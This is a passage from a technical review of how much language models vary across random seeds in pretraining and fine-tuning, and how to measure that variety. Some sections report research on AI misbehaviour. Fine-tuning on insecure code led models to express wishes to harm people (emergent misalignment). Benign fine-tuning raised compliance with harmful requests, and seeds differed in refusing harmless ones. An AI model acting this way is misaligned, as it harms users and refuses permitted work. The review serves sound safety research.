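where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of examples whose answer at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that a switch to any single competitor would change. With Model 1 deployed in the example above, switching to Model 2 changes one answer and switching to Model 3 changes four others, so the ambiguity is 50% and the discrepancy 40%.

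Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Marx and his co-authors construct four classifiers that are each wrong on a different quarter of the data. Any two disagree on half the examples, so the discrepancy is 50%, but every example gets a different answer from one of the four, so the ambiguity is 100%. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which defendants will reoffend, they allowed competing classifiers to be 1% less accurate than the best linear classifier and found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%.

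Marx and colleagues could search all linear classifiers exactly. For neural networks, only the pool is available, and they warn that a sample may understate both measures because it omits some competing models. Ambiguity also never falls as a pool grows, so comparing a pool of ten with a pool of a hundred on this measure is unfair to the smaller pool. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to models that output risks, counting an example when its estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

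A pool's members may also be good at different things. For *spectral discordance*, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, rank all the candidates on each of M tasks, convert the ranks to percentiles, and correlate every pair of tasks across the candidates:

D = 1 − (average correlation between tasks).

D is 0 if the candidates rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It can rise to M/(M − 1) if the rankings tend to oppose each other. Because D uses only ranks, it can be the same for a pool whose scores span a tenth of a point and one whose scores span twenty points. Noise also raises D. If all the candidates were identical and their scores differed only by chance, the rankings would be unrelated and D would be close to 1. A high D is therefore evidence of specialists only if the candidates keep their ranks when tested again.

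### Variance shares

None of these measures says which training stage the differences come from. For that, researchers pretrain several base models and fine-tune each one several times, so that the fine-tuning seeds are nested within the pretraining seeds. The score of fine-tune j from pretraining run i is then

y_ij = μ + P_i + F_ij,

where μ is the overall average, P_i is the effect of the pretraining run, with variance σ_P², and F_ij is the effect of the fine-tune, with variance σ_F². The variance share of pretraining is

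σ_P² / (σ_P² + σ_F²).

In the invented example from the discussion of costs, the standard deviations were 4 points for pretraining and 2 for fine-tuning, so pretraining accounts for 16/20, or 80%, of the variance.

Many papers report an F statistic instead. With n fine-tunes per run, F is n times the variance of the runs' average scores, divided by the variance among fine-tunes of the same run. The expected value of the top is nσ_P² + σ_F² and that of the bottom is σ_F², so

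σ_P² / σ_F² ≈ (F − 1) / n,

and the variance share of pretraining is about (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n).

The division by n is easy to forget, and it matters a great deal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports F for five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tunes each. With n = 20, an F of 5 sounds large and would pass most significance tests, yet it gives pretraining only a sixth of the variance. It takes an F of 21 for the two stages to contribute equally. (Captions in that paper print the ratio upside down, but the main text has it the right way up.)

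Five pretraining runs are also too few to estimate well how much pretraining runs vary in general. If the run averages follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for their variance stretches from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. Narrowing that interval takes more pretraining runs, and adding fine-tunes doesn't help much. Test noise also distorts the split, because it is counted in the within-run variance and makes fine-tuning look more important than it is. Finally, a source can account for 90% of the spread and still matter little if the total spread is negligible.

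### The effective number of models

To say how many distinct models a pool contains, one can borrow a formula that is common in physics and neuroscience, the participation ratio. It starts from the table of correlations between all N models. The eigenvalues λ of that table measure how much variation lies along each independent direction, and

N_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

This is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and N if it spreads evenly over N of them. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalues sum to N and their squares sum to N + N(N − 1)ρ², which gives

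N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ²).

Ten models with a correlation of 0.98 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9604) ≈ 1.04 models. At 0.80 they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.64) ≈ 1.5. Chang and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.98 for models with the same base and close to 0.80 for models with different pretraining seeds.

*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) raised this question about climate projections that average many models as if they were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used the participation ratio to express a panel of language-model judges as an equivalent number of independent human labelers.

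By this formula, ten pretraining runs count as only 1.5 models, and more runs would hardly raise that number. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ², so at a correlation of 0.80 even a million runs would count as fewer than 1.6 models. But much of that correlation comes from prompts that are easy or hard for every model. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, notes that a low ratio can come from a shared signal even when errors are independent.

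One option is to subtract the pool's average profile from each model before computing the ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does something similar when it measures the variety of language models' answers, so that the ratio describes the shape of the spread and leaves out what the answers have in common. Subtracting the average changes the result a lot. Ten equally correlated models now count as 9, whether their correlation is 0.98 or 0.80, because their remaining differences are spread evenly, however small they are.

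The centered version is good at detecting families. Suppose a pool has two base models with five fine-tunes each, correlated at 0.98 within a family and 0.80 across families. The pool counts as 1.2 models before centering and 1.4 after. The centered count is far below its maximum of 9 because nearly all the remaining variation is the difference between the two families. It seems best to report the centered count together with the size of the spread, since neither means much alone.

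In the best-of-N formula, N is the number of independent draws of the stress-test score, so N_eff should not replace it. Ten separate pretraining runs provide ten such draws, even if all ten models do badly on the same prompts.

### Why distance between weights won't do

Comparing weights needs no test inputs, but it doesn't reliably show how differently two models behave, because very different weights can produce the same behavior. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. A layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 factorial such orderings.

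Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, compared the two kinds of distance directly. They defined the distance between networks f and g through their outputs,

‖f − g‖² = average over inputs x of |f(x) − g(x)|²,

and tracked it while an image classifier trained. For most of training, the distance the weights moved between one pass through the data and the next was *negatively* correlated with the change in outputs. Three networks with different starting weights moved ever further apart in weight space, yet in the early stages their outputs followed almost the same path. They separated only later.

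Language models show a similar mismatch. Kishino and colleagues followed Pythia models through 10,000 steps late in pretraining. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, their fitted curves imply that taking ten times as many steps multiplies the squared distance between weights by about 8, but the squared distance between log probabilities by only about 2. A developer who picked checkpoints that were far apart in weight space would therefore get much less variety than the distances suggest. The presence of a barrier between two models is a better measure than raw distance, but it also concerns weights and loss, so the developer would still need to test the outputs.

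### The choice of inputs, and the rare candidate

All the output measures average over a set of inputs, and the choice of that set can determine the result. In the example, either questions 3 to 7 or questions 1, 2, 8 and 9 could seem like a reasonable short test. The three models are indistinguishable on the first set, but Models 1 and 3 disagree on every question in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 language models, whose accuracies on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another all fell between 83.4% and 84.4%. As with the fifty image classifiers, the spread was much larger on most of the stress tests. Scores on the 12 stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated with one another, except where two tests targeted the same weakness.

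It also helps to check what the candidates disagree about. D'Amour and colleagues compared 20 fine-tunes of one base model, which scored how similar pairs of sentences were. The main pattern in their deviations from the average accounted for 22% of the variation. The sentence pairs at its extremes combined a man or a woman with a stereotypically male or female job. A single disagreement rate would have mixed this pattern with harmless differences in scoring.

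Random inputs are a poor way to find rare behavior. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the average distance between two networks to within a few percent. But if two candidates differ on only one input in a thousand, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of those inputs.

Averaging over candidates hides outliers in the same way. Suppose 99 candidates in a pool of 100 are near-copies that disagree with each other on 1% of prompts, while the last disagrees with all of them on 50%. The average disagreement over all pairs is about 2%, the same as in a pool where every pair disagrees on 2% of prompts. If every candidate except the outlier has a dangerous fault, only the first pool is useful. Discrepancy, with an ordinary member as the baseline, is 50% in the first pool and 2% in the second, though a large value could equally mean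 that one candidate is broken.

For a specific fault, the most useful measure is the number of candidates that pass the stress test, confirmed on fresh prompts. Even if 30 independent candidates all fail, the true pass rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If the 30 share a base model, that limit applies only to further fine-tunes of that model.

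## Published sets of repeated pretraining runs

Several research groups have pretrained the same model many times and put all the resulting models online. Anyone can download and test them without paying for the pretraining. For most researchers, these sets are the only way to find out what changes with a new pretraining seed.

### What is available

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 reruns of BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words in books and Wikipedia articles. It also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, 140 in total.

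*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds to each of the five smallest Pythia models, which predict the next word. Including the original runs, there are fifty runs with 154 checkpoints each. The training program shuffles documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents appear side by side. Six extra runs change only the starting weights or only the data.

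For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google text model, five times at each of three sizes. DataDecide, a suite by Magnusson and colleagues, covers 25 training corpora with three seeds each, for 75 complete runs at the largest size.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) released twenty models with about a billion weights each. Ten differ in their starting weights and ten in data order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) released the Parc models, which repeat three network designs with the same six seeds. The designs are the transformer, which is standard for language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. The Parc runs are short, at about 2 billion tokens.

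| Set | Complete runs | Weights per model | What the seed changes | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 110 million | starting weights, data order | 1, or 29 for five runs |
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14 to 410 million | starting weights, data order and packing | 154 |
| T5 set | 5 at each of 3 sizes | 220 million, 770 million, 3 billion | starting weights, sample of web text | 1 |
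| DataDecide, largest size | 3 for each of 25 corpora | 1 billion | starting weights, data order | many |
| *Signal and Noise* set | 10 and 10 | 1 billion | starting weights or data order | about 160 |
| Parc | 6 for each of 3 designs | 130 to 169 million | starting weights, probably data order | 73 |

A small set of pretraining runs can easily miss an uncommon trait. A trait that one run in ten acquires has a 93% chance of appearing in a set of 25, but only a 27% chance in a set of three. A small set also gives a poor estimate of the spread between runs, though DataDecide partly compensates by having 25 groups of three runs, each on a different corpus. If the seed matters equally for every corpus, these groups provide as much information about the spread as 51 runs on one corpus.

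### How much the scores vary

Madaan and colleagues pretrained ten copies of a 7-billion-weight model, the largest model for which anyone has reported that many runs. They have not released the copies. The table shows some of their results at the end of training, and its last column gives the 95% margin of error from the limited number of questions.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across ten seeds | Margin of error |
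|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | ±0.93 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | ±1.99 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | ±2.74 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | ±8.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | ±3.98 |

These differences are small. By the best-of-N formula, keeping the best of the ten would gain about 0.2 points on HellaSwag and 1.3 on ARC Challenge, and part of that gain would be luck.

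The margin of error estimates how much a score would change with fresh questions. The spread across seeds is smaller because all ten models answered the same questions, many of which are easy for every model or hard for every model. A developer who compares candidates on a shared test can therefore detect smaller differences than the margins imply.

Madaan and colleagues changed only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed, which might understate the spread, though evidence from smaller models suggests not by much. Kim and colleagues trained groups of five models with 300 million weights each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would give about 0.0105. Five models per group give only rough estimates,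 but Kim and colleagues note that earlier work also suggests a small disturbance is enough to produce most of the spread.

Other models of around a billion weights vary more. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between runs reaches 2 points of accuracy for some corpora. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, even with the data order fixed. HellaSwag was relatively stable there too, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues found that the benchmarks that vary most between seeds also tend to fluctuate most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Some of the spread between seeds may therefore be temporary, and another thousand training steps would have changed it.

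### Separating luck in the seeds from luck in the questions

A score averaged over 25 seeds depends on which seeds and test questions the researchers happened to use. Sellam and colleagues released their models with the multi-bootstrap, a method that accounts for both. It starts from a table with one row per question and one column per pretraining seed.

1. Draw a new set of columns at random from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice and others not at all. Draw a new set of rows in the same way.
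2. Compute the average score on the redrawn table.
3. Repeat this about a thousand times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty of the original average.

To compare two training recipes, one computes the difference between them on each redrawn table. If each model from one recipe is paired with one from the other that started from the same base model, both recipes use the same draw of seeds, which cancels the random variation they share. If there are several fine-tunes per seed, one averages their results first.

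Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias as the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a model's predictions about whom a pronoun refers to and the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 pretraining seeds, while accuracy on the same test barely varied. They then compared two remedies, both using text with the gendered pronouns swapped. Brief extra training on this text brought the average correlation to 0.256, and pretraining 25 new models on it from scratch brought it to 0.192.

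The evidence that the second remedy is better is weak, with a p-value of 0.132 when both the seeds and the occupations are redrawn. Redrawing only the seeds gives 0.005, which looks convincing, and redrawing only the occupations gives 0.053. The 25 seeds seemed to be enough, but the 60 occupations were too few.

The multi-bootstrap estimates how a training recipe performs on average across seeds, but a developer choosing from a pool of trained models has to deploy one particular model. The candidates' seeds are already fixed, so it makes more sense to resample only the test questions and count how often the same candidate scores highest.

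### Similar scores, different answers

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that pretraining is largely stable. Models of the same size reach similar accuracy whatever the seed, and they improve at about the same points in training.

The same study shows that this implies little about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of seed 0 using Cohen's κ, which has the same form as error consistency but is based on how often two models choose the same option, right or wrong. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If each question has four options and the models choose each option about equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models answer three in eight questions differently.

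Meanwhile, the runs' answers kept getting closer to their own final answers. So each run was settling down, but not on the same answers as the others. Much of this may be harmless, because models this small often have to guess. (The early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge either. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all began with the same wrong default answer.)

Two of the fifty runs went badly wrong, both at the largest size, 410 million weights. Their loss spiked during training, and their final scores fell more than two standard deviations below average. A developer who paid for ten runs at that size would have got eight usable models. Runs like these two differ from the others but are useless as candidates, and they inflate any measure of a pool's diversity.

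Spotting such runs early would save compute. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted the checkpoints into five states by statistics of the weights, such as size and variance. The two bad runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped. But a reliable forecast of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, so stopping a bad run then would save only a sixth of its compute.

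### How runs diverge and reconverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. They took five seeds at each size and measured the average KL divergence between them on 4,662 tokens of text. The distance went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, every model gives nearly equal probability to every token, so the distance hardly changes.
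- From step 16 to step 256, the models learn how common each token is and quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use context, each in its own way, and quickly move apart.
- After that they slowly become more alike again. This phase begins at about the time that models form induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

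The loss fell throughout, so all the models were improving in the third phase while becoming less alike. In the final phase, larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The MultiBERTs also moved apart and then slowly back together, though their first intermediate checkpoint comes too late to show the early phases.

The trend with size may be even stronger than it looks. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 is one of the two bad runs at 410 million weights, so four of the ten possible pairs at that size include a bad run.

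Michaelov and colleagues report closer agreement among their Parc models, whose word probabilities correlate at 0.93 or more from step 80 onward, across seeds and even across the three network designs. But a high correlation is easy to get. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that based their predictions only on how common each word is would correlate almost perfectly, even if one were much more confident than the other. Michaelov and colleagues also find that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the variation in word probabilities. The Parc runs also stop after about as many tokens as the PolyPythias models had processed by step 1,000, when agreement between seeds peaked.

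### Whether large models need fewer candidates

If larger models reconverge faster, perhaps the developer of a very large model can skip repeated pretraining, because every run would produce nearly the same model.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PolyPythias models could continue a repeated string of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds learned to do it and others never did. At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten seeds succeeded. The skill appeared suddenly, when several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) learned the right pattern. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump recovered most of the skill. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and more reliably, so there would be no need to choose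 among large models for this task, since all of them would be able to do it.

Larger models attempt harder tasks, and each task may have its own size threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that near the size where a skill emerges, runs split into a group that has it and a group that lacks it. To avoid full reruns, the researchers gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and continued pretraining 80 times for each data mixture. These copies started with most of their weights in common, so full reruns might split differently.

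A small spread between runs can be misleading. The ten 7-billion-weight models all scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a standard deviation of half a point. Their scores were similar because none of them had learned the task in that format. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single 13-billion-weight model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, nearly four times as many as each of the ten runs used. Nobody knows how much the timing of that jump would vary between seeds.

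The more basic problem is that convergence on average says very little about rare inputs. Suppose a model's loss is ε bits per token above the lowest possible. This excess is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. KL divergence is never negative, so on any group of contexts that makes up a share q of the text,

average divergence from the truth ≤ ε / q.

With an excess of 0.01 bits and a group that makes up one token in 10,000, the limit is 100 bits. Two models that make opposite choices with 99.9% confidence are only about 10 bits apart, so both could be within 0.01 bits of perfect overall and still make opposite choices in every context of that group. Their disagreement would add 0.001 bits to the average distance between them, and a random sample of 4,662 tokens would have a 63% chance of missing the group.

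Fehlauer and colleagues found that models converged well on common tokens and function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On infrequent tokens, the models ended further apart than they were before training. Larger models may come to agree on these tokens too, but there will always be rarer inputs, and stress tests often target them.

The T5 models provide a more direct test across sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned them to score the quality of text, and found that models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more on unfamiliar outputs than models that shared a pretraining seed. The gap persisted at 3 billion weights. This is evidence that differences between pretraining runs don't simply fade with size, but the three sizes cover only a factor of 14, which is a narrow basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

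Large models do not always train smoothly. Both failed PolyPythias runs were at the largest size, and the timing of the training phases varied most at that size, even excluding those runs.

Where large runs converge, extra candidates are worth less, but the developer may still need just as many. If one run in ten avoids a fault, the chance of finding such a run depends on how many runs there are, not on how similar they are on ordinary text.

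### What the public sets cannot do

The models in these sets are small. A PolyPythias model with 410 million weights took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to pretrain, so a run of 10²⁶ operations uses more than 100,000 times as much compute. Few larger models have been pretrained more than once. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion weights, but repeated only two configurations, both at 3 billion weights, with three seeds each.

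Almost all the published models are base models, so researchers who want to test behaviors such as refusing harmful requests must add post-training themselves, as Chang and colleagues did. Their post-training is usually far shorter than what a leading developer would use. The models are also trained mostly on English text. All the sets except DataDecide and Parc hold the recipe fixed apart from size and seed, so researchers can't use them to measure how much more variety a developer would get by also changing the data or the training settings.

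A developer also can't use these models as candidates for its own product. If its 500-billion-weight assistant has a fault, it can't replace the assistant with a small Pythia model that lacks the fault. But it can use the public sets to try out a stress test, or to estimate how often separate pretraining runs differ on that test, before deciding whether to pay for a second run.

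## Fine-tuning one base model many times

Most people who adapt a large model have only one base model, so the natural way to get more candidates is to repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights. The random seed changed only the starting weights of a new final layer and the order of the training examples.

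On held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. That is a scaled disagreement of about 0.43, compared with about 1.8 for models with independent errors. By the ordinary test, the 100 models were nearly identical.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which checks whether a model relies on shortcuts. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. HANS includes pairs for which this assumption fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". There are only two possible answers (implied or not), so guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy on five kinds of pair in which the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

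| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest of 100 | Average | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
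| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the swapped sentences in the first row, the best model scores 47 points above the average. This is roughly what the best-of-N formula predicts, which is a gain of about 43 points for 100 draws with the observed standard deviation of 17. Someone who needed a model that is sensitive to word order would gain a great deal by testing all 100, although even the best one gets a third of these easy pairs wrong.

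The last row is less encouraging, because the best of 100 models gets only 4% right. Since all the models were fine-tuned from the same base model, the experiment can't show whether training on MNLI makes this error unavoidable. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variety.

### Starting weights, data order and luck

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separately varied the two things that the seed had changed, the starting weights and the order of the data. They used a larger BERT with 340 million weights, of which only the 2,048 in the final layer started at random. On each of three small datasets, they combined 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders, for 625 runs. On a fourth, larger dataset, they used 15 of each, which brought the total to 2,100 runs.

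Starting weights and data order mattered about equally, and varying either one alone produced most of the spread. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the standard deviation was 6.1 points across all runs, 5.8 among runs with the same starting weights, and 5.9 among runs with the same data order. So a developer who can vary only the data order still gets nearly all of the spread. Kim and colleagues found much the same for pretraining.

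Much of this spread doesn't help in choosing a better model, though. On the three small datasets, some runs failed partway through and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer. On two of these datasets, the scores form two peaks, one for the runs that worked and one for those that failed. Like the two bad PolyPythias runs, the failed runs only reduce the number of usable candidates.

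On RTE, a small test of implication, the best of Dodge and colleagues' 625 runs scored 77.3%, compared with 70.0% in earlier published work with the same model. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they used the same 277 validation examples to choose the best run and to report its score.

Nearly all of the spread in test scores among fine-tunes of one base model can come from the chance selection of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC. For the smaller model, error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across seeds, but the estimated standard deviation on unlimited fresh data was only 0.21 points. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set beat the average by just 0.09 points on the test set. For the larger model, whose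 fine-tuning is less stable, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the spread reflected real differences between the fine-tuned models.

The amount of training data also seems to affect how much the models differ. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was 4.3 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 0.3 points on a set of paired questions more than a hundred times as large. But models trained on a large dataset can still differ on unfamiliar inputs, as those trained on MNLI did when they ranged from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences.

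### Newer models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied the known tendency of safety-trained models to become more willing to help with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless material. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfills.

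The score varied most for Llama after four passes through one dataset, from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that 0.09 range is probably sampling noise, since the models generated text partly at random. If a model had an independent 78% chance of fulfilling each request, its scores on five tests would typically span about 0.05. That is a high estimate of the noise, because most models are more consistent than this from one attempt to the next. However, 0.09 is the widest range among 20 settings, so it is likely to include some luck.

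For a developer, it matters more that harmfulness rose with every seed. Fraser and colleagues found a substantial rise over the original model in every setting. Changing the training data reduced harmfulness much more than changing the seed did. When they fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the training questions, harmfulness rose far less, and after one pass through one dataset it fell.

Other recent experiments also found faults that changing the seed doesn't remove. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that models that write out their reasoning before answering often stop doing so properly after ordinary fine-tuning. With both seeds tried on Qwen3-8B, the share of chemistry answers with valid reasoning fell to about 10% by step 400 and to zero by step 700.

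Changing only the seed of a fine-tune can affect some of the model's traits much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, with three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, but their accuracy differed by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any tested change to the data or recipe. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of a safety fine-tune differed by at most 2.3 points in how often the model responded unsafely to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in how often it refused harmless ones.

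Reinforcement learning has an extra source of randomness because the model learns from answers it samples during training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, rewards a model's better attempts at a problem over its worse ones. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GRPO tended to be more sensitive to the seed than a method that learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, and the paper suggests sampling during training as a possible reason.

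Even so, ordinary scores after reinforcement learning often vary very little between runs. In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint scored within 0.9 points of each other on three tests of finding items on a computer screen. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the programming scores of 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of about half a point or less across three seeds, though the rates of specific kinds of failure varied by up to 3.3 points.

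Less direct measures can vary much more. *Why2Speak* (2026) estimates how much a model's actions depend on the reasoning it writes down. Three runs that rewarded only accuracy gave estimates of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. Three runs are very few, but if this holds more widely, developers who want a model whose written reasoning they can trust have good reason to train several.

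### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. In the original example, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its outputs then expressed a wish to harm people. A developer would want to know whether fine-tuning with some random seeds teaches the narrow task without causing the broader misbehavior.

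Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of code, once with insecure code and once with secure code, and repeated this with a second seed. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 240 unrelated prompts for alignment, from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the models trained on insecure code scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

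| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein classify the first two models as consistently misaligned, the next three as inconsistent, and the other seven as unaffected. In each of the three inconsistent models, both seeds had effects in the same direction, but only the larger effect was statistically significant. The second seed had the larger effect in all five models. By chance, one seed or the other would do so about one time in 16, so this may be luck, or the second seed's data order may have been worse for every model.

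Both DeepSeek-V3.1 seeds became misaligned, but stopping early prevented this. At step 8 of 40, neither run was significantly misaligned, and they had learned 93% and 100% of the coding task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent it without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a more deliberate search, in which the researchers varied the learning schedule (the size of the training steps at each stage) to push one narrow fine-tune towards different solutions. They did not find strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is evidence that, for some faults, a better-behaved version is hard to reach from a given base model and dataset, although the researchers may not have tried the right schedules.

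### A continuous spread or two kinds of model

How useful a pool of models is depends heavily on how their scores are distributed. Suppose one fine-tune in ten learns the right rule, the rest learn a shortcut, and scores barely vary within each group. The good models are then three standard deviations above the pool's average, and 29 seeds give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the scores instead followed a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, only one model in 740 would be that good. A 95% chance of finding one would take about 2,200 seeds, and the best of 29 would be only about two standard deviations above average.

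Testing is also easier when the candidates split into two groups. The groups in this example are 3.3 standard deviations apart, so a fairly noisy stress test can distinguish them, and the developer can stop as soon as one good model turns up. With a continuous spread, the next candidate might always be slightly better, and it gets harder to distinguish the best models from those that scored well by chance.

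The advantage in score depends on the good group being small. If half the models are good, they score only one standard deviation above the average, slightly less than the 1.16 expected from the best of five on a bell curve. But the developer then hardly needs a pool, because five seeds have a 97% chance of including a good model.

The clearest differences among fine-tuning runs are between those that worked and those that failed. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026), four GRPO runs trained a 3-billion-weight model on a number puzzle. Two ended at 7.7% and the others reached 43–47%, so the average of 26.4% is far from all four results. As with the failed BERT runs, an ordinary test is enough to show the difference.

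A split between models is more useful if the ordinary test misses it. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence of such a split, using the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues. It groups the models by whether the loss rises along the straight line between two models' weights, and finds two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tend to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so they fail on swapped sentences, while those in the larger cluster use grammatical structure and do better.

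The models that use grammar are more likely to rely on a different shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every clause inside it. For example, they may label "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying "The artist slept". A developer who chose the model that did best on swapped sentences could easily end up with one that makes this mistake.

Juneja and colleagues also note that models near the boundary of one cluster behave a little like those in the other. Scores vary even within the better cluster, so testing more models remains worthwhile after finding one in that cluster.

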